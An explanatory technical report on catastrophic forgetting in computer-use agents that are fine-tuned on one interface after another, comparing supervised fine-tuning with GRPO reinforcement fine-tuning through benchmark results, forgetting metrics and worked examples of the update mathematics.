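# Catastrophic forgetting in continually fine-tuned computer-use agents, and whether reinforcement fine-tuning limits it

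## Computer-use agents, grounding and the two ways of fine-tuning them

A computer-use agent, or GUI agent, is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs an action, such as a click at a given position, some text to type or a scroll. A separate program carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and passes it back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a step limit. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling in online forms and updating customer records as typical jobs, along with longer ones such as installing a program, testing it and troubleshooting problems that appear on screen.

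An agent may need to handle new screens because an operating system update rearranges the menus, or because the firm that built it for phones wants it to work on the web. Developers then fine-tune the agent, which means training the existing model further on the new screens. Each round of fine-tuning can make the agent worse at operating the screens it handled before. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

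There are two main ways to fine-tune. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of correct answers that someone has supplied. In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. Several researchers hold that RFT causes much less forgetting than SFT. Most of the direct evidence on computer-use agents dates from 2026 and comes from small models.

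### Grounding

To click a button, an agent first has to find it. Turning an instruction into a position on the screen is called grounding, and *Continual GUI Agents* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the core of what these agents do. Given a screenshot and an instruction such as "open settings", the model writes four numbers, [x1, y1, x2, y2], which are the pixel coordinates of the top-left and bottom-right corners of a box around the element.

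Under the usual scoring rule, a prediction is correct if the centre of the predicted box falls inside the true element, because the agent would click at that centre. For example, if the settings icon occupies [1190, 30, 1230, 70] and the model predicts [1180, 20, 1220, 60], the predicted centre is (1200, 40), which lies inside the icon. The prediction is counted as correct even though the overlap of the two boxes is only about 39% of the area they cover together. A box far too large would also be counted as correct if its centre fell inside the icon. Grounding accuracy therefore measures where the agent would click, and is a poor measure of how well the model judges the element's size.

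Small losses in grounding can greatly reduce how often an agent completes a whole task. If a task takes twenty clicks, each click succeeds 95% of the time and the agent never recovers from a miss, it completes the task only about 36% of the time. Real agents recover from some misses, so this estimate is pessimistic, but it shows why researchers worry about a drop of a few percentage points in accuracy.

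Liu and colleagues recount that early agents worked from structured representations such as a page's HTML code. Current ones mostly work from pixels, which makes them usable on any screen but also exposes them to visual changes that might barely alter the underlying code. For example, a redesign that moves a button across the window can leave most of the HTML unchanged but change the coordinates the agent has to produce.

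### How strong current agents are

The ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark tests only grounding, in professional software on high-resolution displays. Li, Meng and colleagues point out in *ScreenSpot-Pro* that targets are smaller there. The OSWorld benchmark tests whole tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as 361 tasks on a virtual machine running the Ubuntu operating system, with an evaluation function that scores the outcome. The maintained version of OSWorld is OSWorld-Verified.

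The table compares some of the strongest models with smaller or older ones. The OSWorld-Verified figures come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of 7 August. The ScreenSpot-Pro figures come from OpenAI, except the one for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which Liu and colleagues report.

| Model | Parameters | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
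| GPT-6 Astra | not public | 92.7% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | not public | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 35 billion, 3 billion active | – | 80.4% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 8 billion | – | 46.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7 billion | – | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72 billion | – | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3 billion | 16.1% | – |

These numbers are slightly out of date. In November 2026 the company released a successor, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims further gains in computer use. An agent framework, which adds software around a model, had already reached 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified by August, according to Yutori.

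The last row matters most here because Liu and colleagues fine-tune that model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in all their experiments. The other studies of continual learning in computer-use agents use models of roughly the same size, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In October, Qwen3.8 Max led OSWorld-Verified with 86.1%, according to the leaderboard kept by Steel, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents. A text-only model from the same family has "2.4T" in its name, for 2.4 trillion parameters, which is 800 times as many as Qwen2.5-VL-3B has.

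Model size doesn't fully explain the difference in performance. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger version of the 3B model, scored 5.0% on OSWorld-Verified, while Holo3, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, scored 80.4%. The models in the forgetting studies are small, but many of them also belong to an older generation with far less training in computer use.

This limits what the studies can establish about frontier agents. On the easier ScreenSpot benchmarks, which cover ordinary mobile, desktop and web screens, Qwen2.5-VL-3B starts at 72.1% (version 1) and 73.6% (version 2), so it has plenty of skill to lose. It has much less to lose on ScreenSpot-Pro, where it starts at 16.1%. The strongest agents now mostly have other problems. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark of long tasks that gives partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on the tasks that need no internet access.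 *OSWorld2.0*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, attributes the failures of the agents it tested to losing track of constraints and skipping verification, and says that basic control of the interface is no longer where they fail. Results from a 3-billion-parameter model may not show how easily such agents would lose their grounding.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In SFT the training set $\mathcal{D}$ consists of pairs. Each pair holds a prompt $x$, here the screenshot and the instruction, and a correct answer $y^{*}$, here the text of the true box. Training minimises the loss

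$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^{*})\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y^{*}|}\log \pi_\theta\left(y^{*}_{t}\mid x,\,y^{*}_{<t}\right)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns to each token, a token being a short piece of text such as a digit or part of a word. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on each token of the correct answer, given the tokens before it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a per-token update.

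The formula does not account for distance on the screen. If the correct digit is 2, probability on 3 raises the loss as much as the same probability on 9. The expectation also covers only the current training set, so any parameter change that improves the fit to the new screens lowers the loss, regardless of its effect on the earlier ones.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning with GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the RFT algorithm behind most of the work on computer-use agents. "Policy" is the field's word for a model considered as a rule for choosing answers. In its usual form, training maximises

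$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

For each prompt, the current model samples a group of $N$ answers, $o_1$ to $o_N$, called rollouts. Liu and colleagues sample four per instruction. Learning from the current model's own rollouts is called "on-policy" learning. A fixed rule compares each answer with the true box and gives it a reward $r_i$, which may depend on the overlap between the boxes or the distance between their centres.

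The advantage $A_i$ is the reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

Suppose one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1, while the other three earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. SFT does not train the model against wrong answers, because its data contain only answers to imitate. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt affects the model only through the KL penalty.

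The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives a token divided by the probability it gave that token when it sampled the answer. The ratio is 1 at sampling, but several updates on the same batch of rollouts can move it far from 1. Clipping limits how much the objective can gain from this. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a common choice, the objective gains nothing more from raising the probability of a token in a good answer above 1.2 times its old value, or from lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer below 0.8 times its old value.

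The clip limits how far the model can move from the version that produced the latest rollouts. Because that version changes with every new batch, a few thousand small steps can still move the model far from where it began, so the clip does not protect against forgetting.

The last term works against this longer drift. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training run, and the penalty grows as the new model's answers depart from the copy's. The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength, and Liu and colleagues use 0.04. When training proceeds in stages, developers can keep the original base model as the reference throughout, or replace it at each stage with the model from the previous stage. If they replace it, the penalty no longer measures how far the model has moved from the original.

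### KL divergence

The penalty measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes $a$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it depends on the order in which one takes them. Consider a screen on which both a gear icon and a menu entry open the settings. The reference model picks each with probability 0.5. After fine-tuning, the new model picks the gear with probability 0.99 and the menu entry with probability 0.01. Then

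$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{ref})=0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5}\approx 0.64$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{ref}\,\|\,\text{new})=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61$$

The first version averages over what the new model does, so it is large when the new model often gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. The second averages over what the reference model did, so it is large when the new model has stopped giving some of the reference model's answers. This difference matters considerably when the concern is lost skills, because as the probability of the menu entry falls to zero, the first version levels off at 0.69 while the second grows without limit.

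The standard GRPO objective uses the first order, with the new model in front, but Liu and colleagues print theirs with the reference model in front. They also omit the clip and put the reference model in the denominator of the ratio. The claim that RFT "stays close in KL" can therefore refer to different quantities in different papers.

At $\beta=0.04$, the penalty for the drift in this example would be between 0.03 and 0.06, depending on the order. That looks small next to an advantage of 1.73, but the training update depends on how steeply each term changes, not just on its size. Training code also estimates the penalty from answers to the current prompts, so it doesn't directly measure how behavior on older screens is changing.

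### Forgetting, and the case for reinforcement

Researchers study forgetting by training a model on a stream, which is a sequence of training sets with one stage of training for each. Liu and colleagues use one stream that runs from mobile to desktop to web screens, and another that runs from normal to high resolution. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss, at a later stage, of an ability that came from the base model or an earlier stage.

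Learning new abilities conflicts with keeping old ones because the same parameters serve both. A low forgetting score therefore means little without a measure of how much the model learned. A model that stops training forgets nothing, and a method that takes very small steps will forget little for that reason alone.

The standard remedies for forgetting predate computer-use agents. Replay mixes stored examples from earlier stages into the new training data. Weight penalties keep the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks close to their old values. Separate modules give each task some parameters of its own and freeze the shared ones. GRPO's KL penalty resembles a weight penalty, but it constrains the model's answers rather than its parameters.

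RFT's supporters think it may make much of this machinery unnecessary. Drawing on earlier research, Liu and colleagues argue that SFT memorises the current task's data and can move the model arbitrarily far from its earlier abilities. They argue that RFT finds its solutions among the model's own answers and stays near the reference model, so it adjusts old abilities gently, whereas SFT would overwrite them.

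That account contains two independent claims about closeness. One concerns the explicit penalty, which a developer can switch off by setting $\beta$ to zero. The other is that learning from the model's own samples favours nearby solutions even without a penalty. Comparing SFT with GRPO can't separate the two, because GRPO also introduces a graded reward, with negative feedback for bad answers, and a different rule for the size of each update. Isolating the causes takes narrower experiments, such as running GRPO without the penalty, or applying the supervised loss to correct answers sampled from the model itself.

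## What agents lose when trained on one interface after another

Most measurements of forgetting in computer-use agents come from two papers published in early 2026. Liu and colleagues train an agent on one type of device after another and test its grounding. In *CGL*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) train an agent on successive categories of phone app and test every action it takes. SFT causes more forgetting than RFT in both experiments. With SFT, the agent trained on app categories loses part of what it learned in earlier stages, while the agent trained on devices mostly loses abilities the base model already had.

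### Training on one device after another

The device stream trains the model in three stages, first on mobile data, then desktop, then web. The mobile data come from Widget Captioning, a dataset that pairs elements on phone screens with short descriptions. The desktop and web data both come from the ShowUI-web dataset. After every stage, Liu and colleagues test the model on mobile, desktop and web screens from ScreenSpot V1 and V2, including the types it hasn't trained on yet. They score text targets, such as a labelled button, separately from icons, so each benchmark yields six scores. The overall figure for a trained model is the plain average of these scores.

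The resolution stream trains the model first on ShowUI-web, at about 1080p, and then on OmniACT, whose screens go up to 4K. The test is ScreenSpot-Pro, which covers six groups of software and again scores text and icons separately. All of ScreenSpot-Pro's screens are high-resolution, so it can show whether the model adapts to larger screens, but not whether training on OmniACT worsens its grounding on ordinary ones.

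Liu and colleagues apply four existing training recipes to Qwen2.5-VL-3B. SeeClick and GUI-Actor use SFT, while GUI-G2 and the hybrid SE-GUI† use RFT with different rewards. GUI-G2 treats each box as a two-dimensional bell curve and gives a graded reward for closeness and coverage. SE-GUI† rewards the overlap of the boxes and the closeness of their centres.

*GUI-AC* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reprints the scores of these four recipes but names OmniACT as the source of the desktop and web stages, which leaves some doubt about the training data.

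### Training on one category of app after another

Yao and colleagues built their benchmark, AndroidControl-CL, from an existing collection of recorded tasks on Android phones. They identified the app in each recording from commands that open an app, app names in the instructions and, where those were missing, the screenshots. They then sorted 89 apps into seven non-overlapping categories: shopping, productivity, communication, travel, system tools, education and entertainment.

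Each category forms one stage and has between 559 and 1,240 recordings. Yao and colleagues use 80% of them for training and 20% for testing, so the test tasks come from the same apps as the training tasks. At each stage, the model trains only on recordings from the new category. They run the stages in three orders. Most of the results again come from Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

The agent sees a screenshot, the instruction and its previous actions, then chooses the next action. Its options include clicking, pressing and holding, scrolling, typing, opening an app, going back and declaring the task finished. The original recordings stored each click as a single point. Yao and colleagues added a box around the element so that a click anywhere inside it can count as correct. They made the boxes with a screen-parsing program and then checked them by hand.

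Step accuracy is the share of steps the agent gets right. Trajectory accuracy is the share of recordings in which it gets every step right. Both depend on grounding, choosing the right kind of action, and typing the right text. Step accuracy could therefore fall because the agent has forgotten which button to press, even if it can still find the buttons.

### Measuring forgetting and transfer

Let $A_{n,k}$ be the accuracy on task $k$ after stage $n$, in a stream of $N$ tasks. The forgetting measure that Yao and colleagues use is

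$$\mathrm{FM}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(A_{N,k}-A_{k,k}\right)$$

For every task except the last, the metric takes the model's accuracy on that task at the end of the stream and subtracts its accuracy just after learning the task, then averages the differences. A negative value means forgetting. Lin and colleagues call the same formula backward transfer, the usual term when later training might also help earlier tasks.

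They also define forward transfer, which concerns tasks the model hasn't reached yet:

$$\mathrm{FWT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=2}^{N}\left(A_{k-1,k}-b_k\right)$$

Here $b_k$ is the base model's accuracy on task $k$. Forward transfer is positive if training on phones and desktops makes the agent better at web pages than the base model was, and negative if it makes the agent worse.

Backward transfer measures how a task's score changes after the model finishes the training stage for that task, so it misses any loss during or before that stage. Suppose the base model scores 80% on phone screens, the mobile stage lowers this to 55%, and later stages raise it to 65%. Backward transfer for phones is then +10 points, although the agent is 15 points worse than the base model. Forward transfer catches some of these losses because it compares the agent with the base model, but it only covers screens that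 the agent hasn't trained on. The simplest check is to compare the final agent with the base model on every task.

### Forgetting across app categories

The supplement to *CGL* lists the step accuracy on every category after every stage, which is enough to work out the forgetting measure by hand. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B in the first of the three orders, in percent:

| Category, in training order | SFT, just learned | SFT, end of stream | Change | GRPO, just learned | GRPO, end of stream | Change |
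|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 79.77 | 70.54 | −9.23 | 79.77 | 79.63 | −0.14 |
| Productivity | 86.49 | 79.52 | −6.97 | 85.22 | 84.74 | −0.48 |
| Communication | 85.30 | 78.90 | −6.40 | 84.20 | 83.43 | −0.77 |
| Travel | 82.06 | 76.41 | −5.65 | 81.98 | 81.34 | −0.64 |
| Tools | 87.81 | 83.24 | −4.57 | 86.71 | 85.74 | −0.97 |
| Education | 74.89 | 69.24 | −5.65 | 75.05 | 74.08 | −0.97 |
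| Entertainment | 80.42 | 80.42 | – | 81.73 | 81.73 | – |

The six changes add up to −38.47 for SFT and −3.97 for GRPO, which gives forgetting measures of −6.41 and −0.66. Yao and colleagues report slightly different values, −5.73 and −0.62, and don't explain the discrepancy. With either set of values, forgetting is more than nine times as large with SFT as with GRPO.

Under SFT, Shopping accuracy falls from 79.77% to 75.62% during the productivity stage, almost half of the total loss, and then declines more slowly. The base model scored 48.02% on Shopping, so by the end the agent has lost about 29% of what it gained in the first stage.

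The average includes some categories that go through many more later training stages than others. Shopping goes through six and Education through one. Education loses 5.65 points in that single stage, the same amount that Travel loses in three.

SFT scores higher than GRPO on four of the six later categories when each is tested just after training on it. Its lead is at most 1.3 points, and it averages 82.8% across all six, against 82.5% for GRPO. So GRPO kept the old skills while learning the new ones almost as well as SFT.

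GRPO's losses are all below one point, and Yao and colleagues don't report repeated runs. On the ScreenSpot benchmarks, Lin and colleagues ran two other RFT methods with three random seeds each, and the individual scores had standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Chance could therefore explain several of GRPO's losses individually, but all six changes are negative, so there is probably a small real loss as well.

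The difference between SFT and GRPO looks larger over whole tasks. At the end of the stream, SFT gets 76.9% of steps right and GRPO 81.5%. But SFT gets every step right in only 23.5% of recordings, compared with 36.8% for GRPO.

When trained on all seven categories at once, SFT gets 83.5% of steps and 41.7% of whole recordings right, slightly better than GRPO's 82.4% of steps. SFT can therefore learn these tasks, but training on them one after another lowers its step accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 0.9 points for GRPO.

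The pattern also holds in other conditions. By the reported figures, the forgetting measure for SFT lies between −5.33 and −6.03 across the three orders, and for GRPO between −0.33 and −0.62. Model size makes some difference:

| Model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion parameters | −6.81 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | −5.73 | −0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | −4.78 | −0.36 |

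Larger models forget less with both methods, though the smallest model comes from a different family. Three sizes are too few to extrapolate to a frontier agent, but the results don't suggest that forgetting under SFT disappears at 7 billion parameters.

SFT can be changed to cause less forgetting. When Yao and colleagues relaxed the rule against old data and mixed 5% of it into each new stage, the measure for the 3B model improved from −5.73 to −3.11. Adding a KL penalty to SFT helped even more.

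### Losing what the base model could do

On the device stream, the main loss comes at the first stage. The table shows average accuracy on ScreenSpot V1 after each stage. Liu and colleagues don't give the transfer figures, but those figures follow from the published scores if text and icons are weighted equally.

| Recipe | Type | After mobile | After desktop | After web | Backward transfer | Forward transfer |
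|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | SFT | 42.3% | 62.1% | 66.4% | +8.7 | −18.5 |
| GUI-Actor | SFT | 61.0% | 76.9% | 75.0% | +1.7 | −4.1 |
| SE-GUI† | RFT | 71.4% | 74.4% | 76.1% | +2.1 | −3.4 |
| GUI-G2 | RFT | 72.2% | 74.8% | 77.1% | +2.3 | −2.8 |

Liu and colleagues give the base model's average as 72.1%, but its six published scores average 73.9%. The other averages in the table are plain means of six scores, so 73.9% is the fairer baseline. GUI-G2 falls a little under two points below that baseline at the mobile stage and ends about three points above it. SeeClick falls more than 31 points below it, then recovers much of the loss but still ends about 7.5 points below.

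Backward transfer is positive for all four recipes and highest for SeeClick, which did the most damage. SeeClick scores so well because the mobile stage left it performing so badly that almost any further training helped. Judged by backward transfer alone, no recipe would appear to forget on this stream, and SeeClick would appear the least prone to forgetting.

The mobile stage made SeeClick worse even on phones. Its accuracy there, averaged over text and icons, fell from about 82% to 56%, then rose to 66% after the desktop stage and 70% after the web stage. Something about the mobile training damaged grounding in general, and the drop is hard to describe as new knowledge replacing old knowledge.

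SeeClick's accuracy on web screens fell from 72.5% to 23% after the mobile stage, then rose to 56% after the desktop stage, before the model had trained on any web data. Desktop training probably wouldn't restore knowledge of web pages that the mobile stage had erased. It seems more likely that much of this knowledge survived and that the mobile stage disturbed something more superficial, such as how the model converts a position on a wide screen into coordinates. Another possible explanation is that the desktop and web data resemble each other, since they come from the same dataset. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

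ScreenSpot's screens, instructions and boxes come from outside the training data, whereas the app-category benchmark is a held-out part of its training data. A model could therefore learn Widget Captioning very well and still do badly on ScreenSpot's phone screens, because the two datasets describe elements or draw their boxes differently. Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy on held-out screens from the training sets, so it's unclear how much of SeeClick's drop is lost skill and how much is a mismatch between datasets.

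The RFT results are also less settled than the averages suggest, because they differ between two versions of the same benchmark. On ScreenSpot V1, GUI-G2's accuracy on web icons falls from 64.1% in the base model to 51.2% after the mobile stage, and recovers only to 54.9% by the end, even though the last stage consists of web data. On ScreenSpot V2, a corrected version of V1, it barely changes between the base model (64.5%) and the mobile stage (64.8%), and finishes at 68.6%. GUI-G2's forward transfer is −2.8 points on V1 and about +4 on V2. The loss on V1 may be an artefact of labelling errors, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge in both benchmarks. SeeClick's accuracy collapses on both, falling on V2 from 73.6% in the base model to 41.7% after the mobile stage.

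SFT's damage to the base model isn't always lasting. GUI-Actor also uses SFT and at first loses about 13 points on V1, but after the desktop stage it leads all four recipes in the table with 76.9%. It ends slightly above the base model on V1 and more than four points above it on V2. RFT's advantage on this stream is clearest after one stage, and by the end the better SFT recipe is only about two points behind GUI-G2.

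SeeClick and GUI-G2 end with the same score on the resolution stream. SeeClick scores 11.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro after the normal-resolution stage and 16.7% after the high-resolution stage, while GUI-G2 scores 14.7% and then 16.7%. The published figure for the base model is 16.1%, but its twelve scores average 14.6%, so both recipes end about two points higher. SeeClick again dips after the first stage, while GUI-G2 does not. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither approach handles a change of resolution well by itself. However, the base model had little skill to lose on this benchmark.

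### Whole tasks in OSWorld

Both of these designs score single predictions on stored screens. Shang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Control for Continual GUI Agent Learning over Application Streams*, train UI-TARS-1.5-7B on eight OSWorld applications in turn and have it carry out whole tasks. With ordinary GRPO, their baseline, the model does lose earlier skills. Its success rate in the media player VLC falls from 37.3% after the first stage to 21.6% after the seventh, then recovers to 31.4% after the eighth.

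Shang and colleagues track this with a different metric, retained performance. They add up how far the agent's score on each earlier application has fallen below its previous best, divide by the sum of those best scores, and subtract the result from one. The GRPO baseline retains 78.2% after stage seven and 93.0% after stage eight. The metric gives no credit for improvements. Because the best of several noisy scores is likely to be inflated by luck, even an agent that forgot nothing would tend to score below 100%.

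The VLC results are seriously noisy. The percentages are consistent with 51 attempts, or 17 tasks tried three times each, so a single attempt is worth about two points. The ordinary forgetting measure for the same baseline is −5.8 after stage seven and +0.9 after stage eight, so whether GRPO forgets on this stream depends on the stage at which one stops. In a shorter stream that went from VLC to the code editor VS Code and then the image editor GIMP, VLC success rose from 37.3% to 41.2%.

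These results make it harder to claim that RFT prevents forgetting in general, because the drop of almost 16 points in one application is much larger than any loss GRPO had on the app-category stream. Shang and colleagues didn't run SFT, so it is unclear whether it would have done worse.

### Other differences between the SFT and RFT runs

The app-category stream has the cleanest comparison of SFT and GRPO, but the two runs differ in learning rate as well as training objective. Yao and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for GRPO. With the optimisers that developers normally use, a learning rate ten times as high makes each parameter update roughly ten times as large, and larger updates can damage old skills whatever the loss function.

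SFT at the higher learning rate learned the new categories about as well as GRPO did, but the similar scores don't show that it needed that rate. If SFT at $10^{-6}$ could reach nearly the same accuracy on new categories, it might forget much less. The missing experiment is to train both methods at several learning rates and compare their forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task.

Every method in that experiment also began with an SFT stage, which is why SFT and GRPO have the same initial score of 79.77% on Shopping. Yao and colleagues did this to give all methods a common starting point, and developers often train these agents this way. The GRPO result therefore describes one stage of SFT followed by six of GRPO. Much of the improvement came from the SFT stage. Before it, the base model got every step right in only 1.86% of recordings, so it presumably had to learn the expected action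 format as well as the tasks.

The shared first stage matters because that is where SeeClick did most of its damage on the device stream. If SFT also harmed the base model's general grounding on the app-category stream, it did so before the SFT and GRPO runs split, and both inherited the harm. Yao and colleagues tested only the phone categories in their stream, where all methods finish far above the base model. They didn't check whether the agents had become worse at desktop software or web pages.

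The comparison by Liu and colleagues has the opposite weakness. RFT starts directly from the base model, but the SFT recipes differ from RFT in more than the loss. GUI-Actor, for example, doesn't write coordinates as text and has to learn another way of pointing at the screen. Some of its early drop could come from that switch. The two SFT recipes also differ by almost 19 points after the mobile stage, more than the 11 points that separate GUI-Actor from GUI-G2. On this stream, the choice of SFT recipe matters at least as much as the choice between SFT and RFT.

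Both streams also leave out changes to apps the agent already knows, which are one of the most common reasons for retraining. In AndroidControl-CL each new stage brings entirely new apps, and the device stream moves to a new platform. Forgetting might look different after a redesign, because the same instruction on nearly the same screen would require different clicks in the old and new versions. Liu and colleagues list app updates, dark mode and changes of language among the shifts they haven't yet studied.

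## Why supervised fine-tuning overwrites earlier skills

Each SFT update raises the probability of one supplied answer on one screen, but thousands of these updates can damage an agent's performance on other screens.

### One update on one click

At each position in an answer, the model gives every possible token a score $z_a$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $\pi(a)=e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. If training could adjust the scores directly, one gradient step on the SFT loss would change them by

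$$\Delta z_a=\eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a=a^{*}]-\pi(a)\big)$$

where $a^{*}$ is the correct token, $\eta$ is the learning rate and the bracket equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The push is the target minus the current probability. A correct token that already has probability 0.98 moves up by only $0.02\eta$, while one with probability 0.01 moves up by $0.99\eta$, almost the maximum. The other tokens lose what the correct one gains, and the model's current favourite loses most.

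Take the settings icon from earlier, which occupies [1190, 30, 1230, 70]. Suppose the annotator clicked at x = 1204, while the model would have clicked at 1210, the exact centre. Both clicks open the settings. If each digit is one token, the update might look like this:

| Digit of x | Annotator's choice | Model's probability for it | Push, in units of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.98 | +0.02 |
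| Second | 2 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Third | 0 | 0.20 | +0.80 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0.10 | +0.90 |

The first two digits determine which part of the screen is clicked, and the model is already nearly certain of them. The last two determine only where the click lands inside the icon, yet they receive 93% of the total update. The update also lowers the score of the third digit the model preferred, although clicking there would have worked.

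Random scatter in the annotators' clicks averages out over many examples, but their habits don't. Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's. The loss therefore reaches its minimum only when the model reproduces the data, including any preference for one side of a button, a certain phrasing or a certain coordinate format. Training on several correct clicks can weaken this effect, and *CGL* does so in its combined SFT and RFT method by sampling points from inside the target box.

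RFT with a reward of 1 for any click inside the icon rewards 1204 and 1210 equally. It also changes the scores of unlikely answers less, because the expected change in a score is proportional to $\pi(a)A(a)$, the answer's probability times its advantage. If a correct answer has probability 0.001, SFT raises its score by nearly the maximum amount, while RFT barely changes it on average. SFT's larger changes can endanger earlier skills, but they can also teach an agent an action it would never have tried.

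The update reaches other screens because the model computes all its scores from shared parameters. In the simplest case, a score is a weighted sum of the input's features $x$. One update then changes the score of answer $a$ on a different screen $x'$ by

$$\eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a=a^{*}]-\pi(a\mid x)\big)\,\langle x,x'\rangle$$

The last factor measures how much the two screens' features overlap. If an old settings page resembles the new one, the update shifts the model's output for the old page toward the new coordinates by a similar amount. Deep networks don't follow this formula exactly, but an update still affects other inputs to the extent that they rely on the same parameters in the same way. If the training set doesn't include the old screens, it has no examples that counteract these shifts.

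### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known case against SFT. The study first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using equal amounts of computation. For RL it used PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on.

One of Chu and colleagues' two tasks is a card game in which the model combines four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task is to follow written directions through city streets. The training answers use compass directions, while the test requires "left" and "right". The prompt always states the current rule. The researchers also changed what the model sees, switching from black to red suits and from New York to other cities.

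| Test | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

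SFT lowered the model's scores on all six tests, while RL raised them. However, the rows with new directions show results for single steps, and with images neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. RL also used a checker that flagged wrong answers and let the model try again. In the text version of the card game, RL gained 6.0 points under the new rule with ten attempts, but only 0.5 with one.

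In the result closest to grounding, Chu and colleagues found that continued RL training improved the model's ability to read the cards in the image, while continued SFT made it worse. They suspect that SFT fits the reasoning tokens at the expense of the card-reading tokens, which are less frequent. The same imbalance could arise in an agent that writes a long explanation before a pair of coordinates.

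Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but their tests measure accuracy on altered versions of the training task. Other researchers, including Liu and colleagues, say that SFT "memorises" to mean that it loses earlier tasks. Both uses describe a model fitted too closely to its latest data, but either failure can occur without the other. An agent fine-tuned on web pages could handle redesigned pages but lose its phone skills, or the reverse. Lambert treats transfer from a single task separately from retention over a sequence of tasks.

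The text navigation result comes closest to forgetting, because the starting model could already handle "left" and "right". Lambert interprets the fall from 80.8% to 1.3% as a sign that the model's spatial reasoning was destroyed. Alternatively, the model may still have been able to find the way but answered in compass directions regardless of the prompt.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this kind of explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They built "fake" environments in which the prompt states a new rule but the scoring still uses the old one. The SFT models did about as well in the fake version of Sokoban as on the original task, and so did a Llama model on the card game. These models could still solve the problems, but they had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training.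 SFT handled unseen rules much better when the training data varied the names of the moves and the values of the cards.

Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on more varied data, which included failed attempts with the checker's messages, and it still did badly. They concluded that SFT itself was the problem. I find fixed prompts a more convincing explanation, because when a game's card values are fixed, a model can fit even varied attempts without using the values in the prompt.

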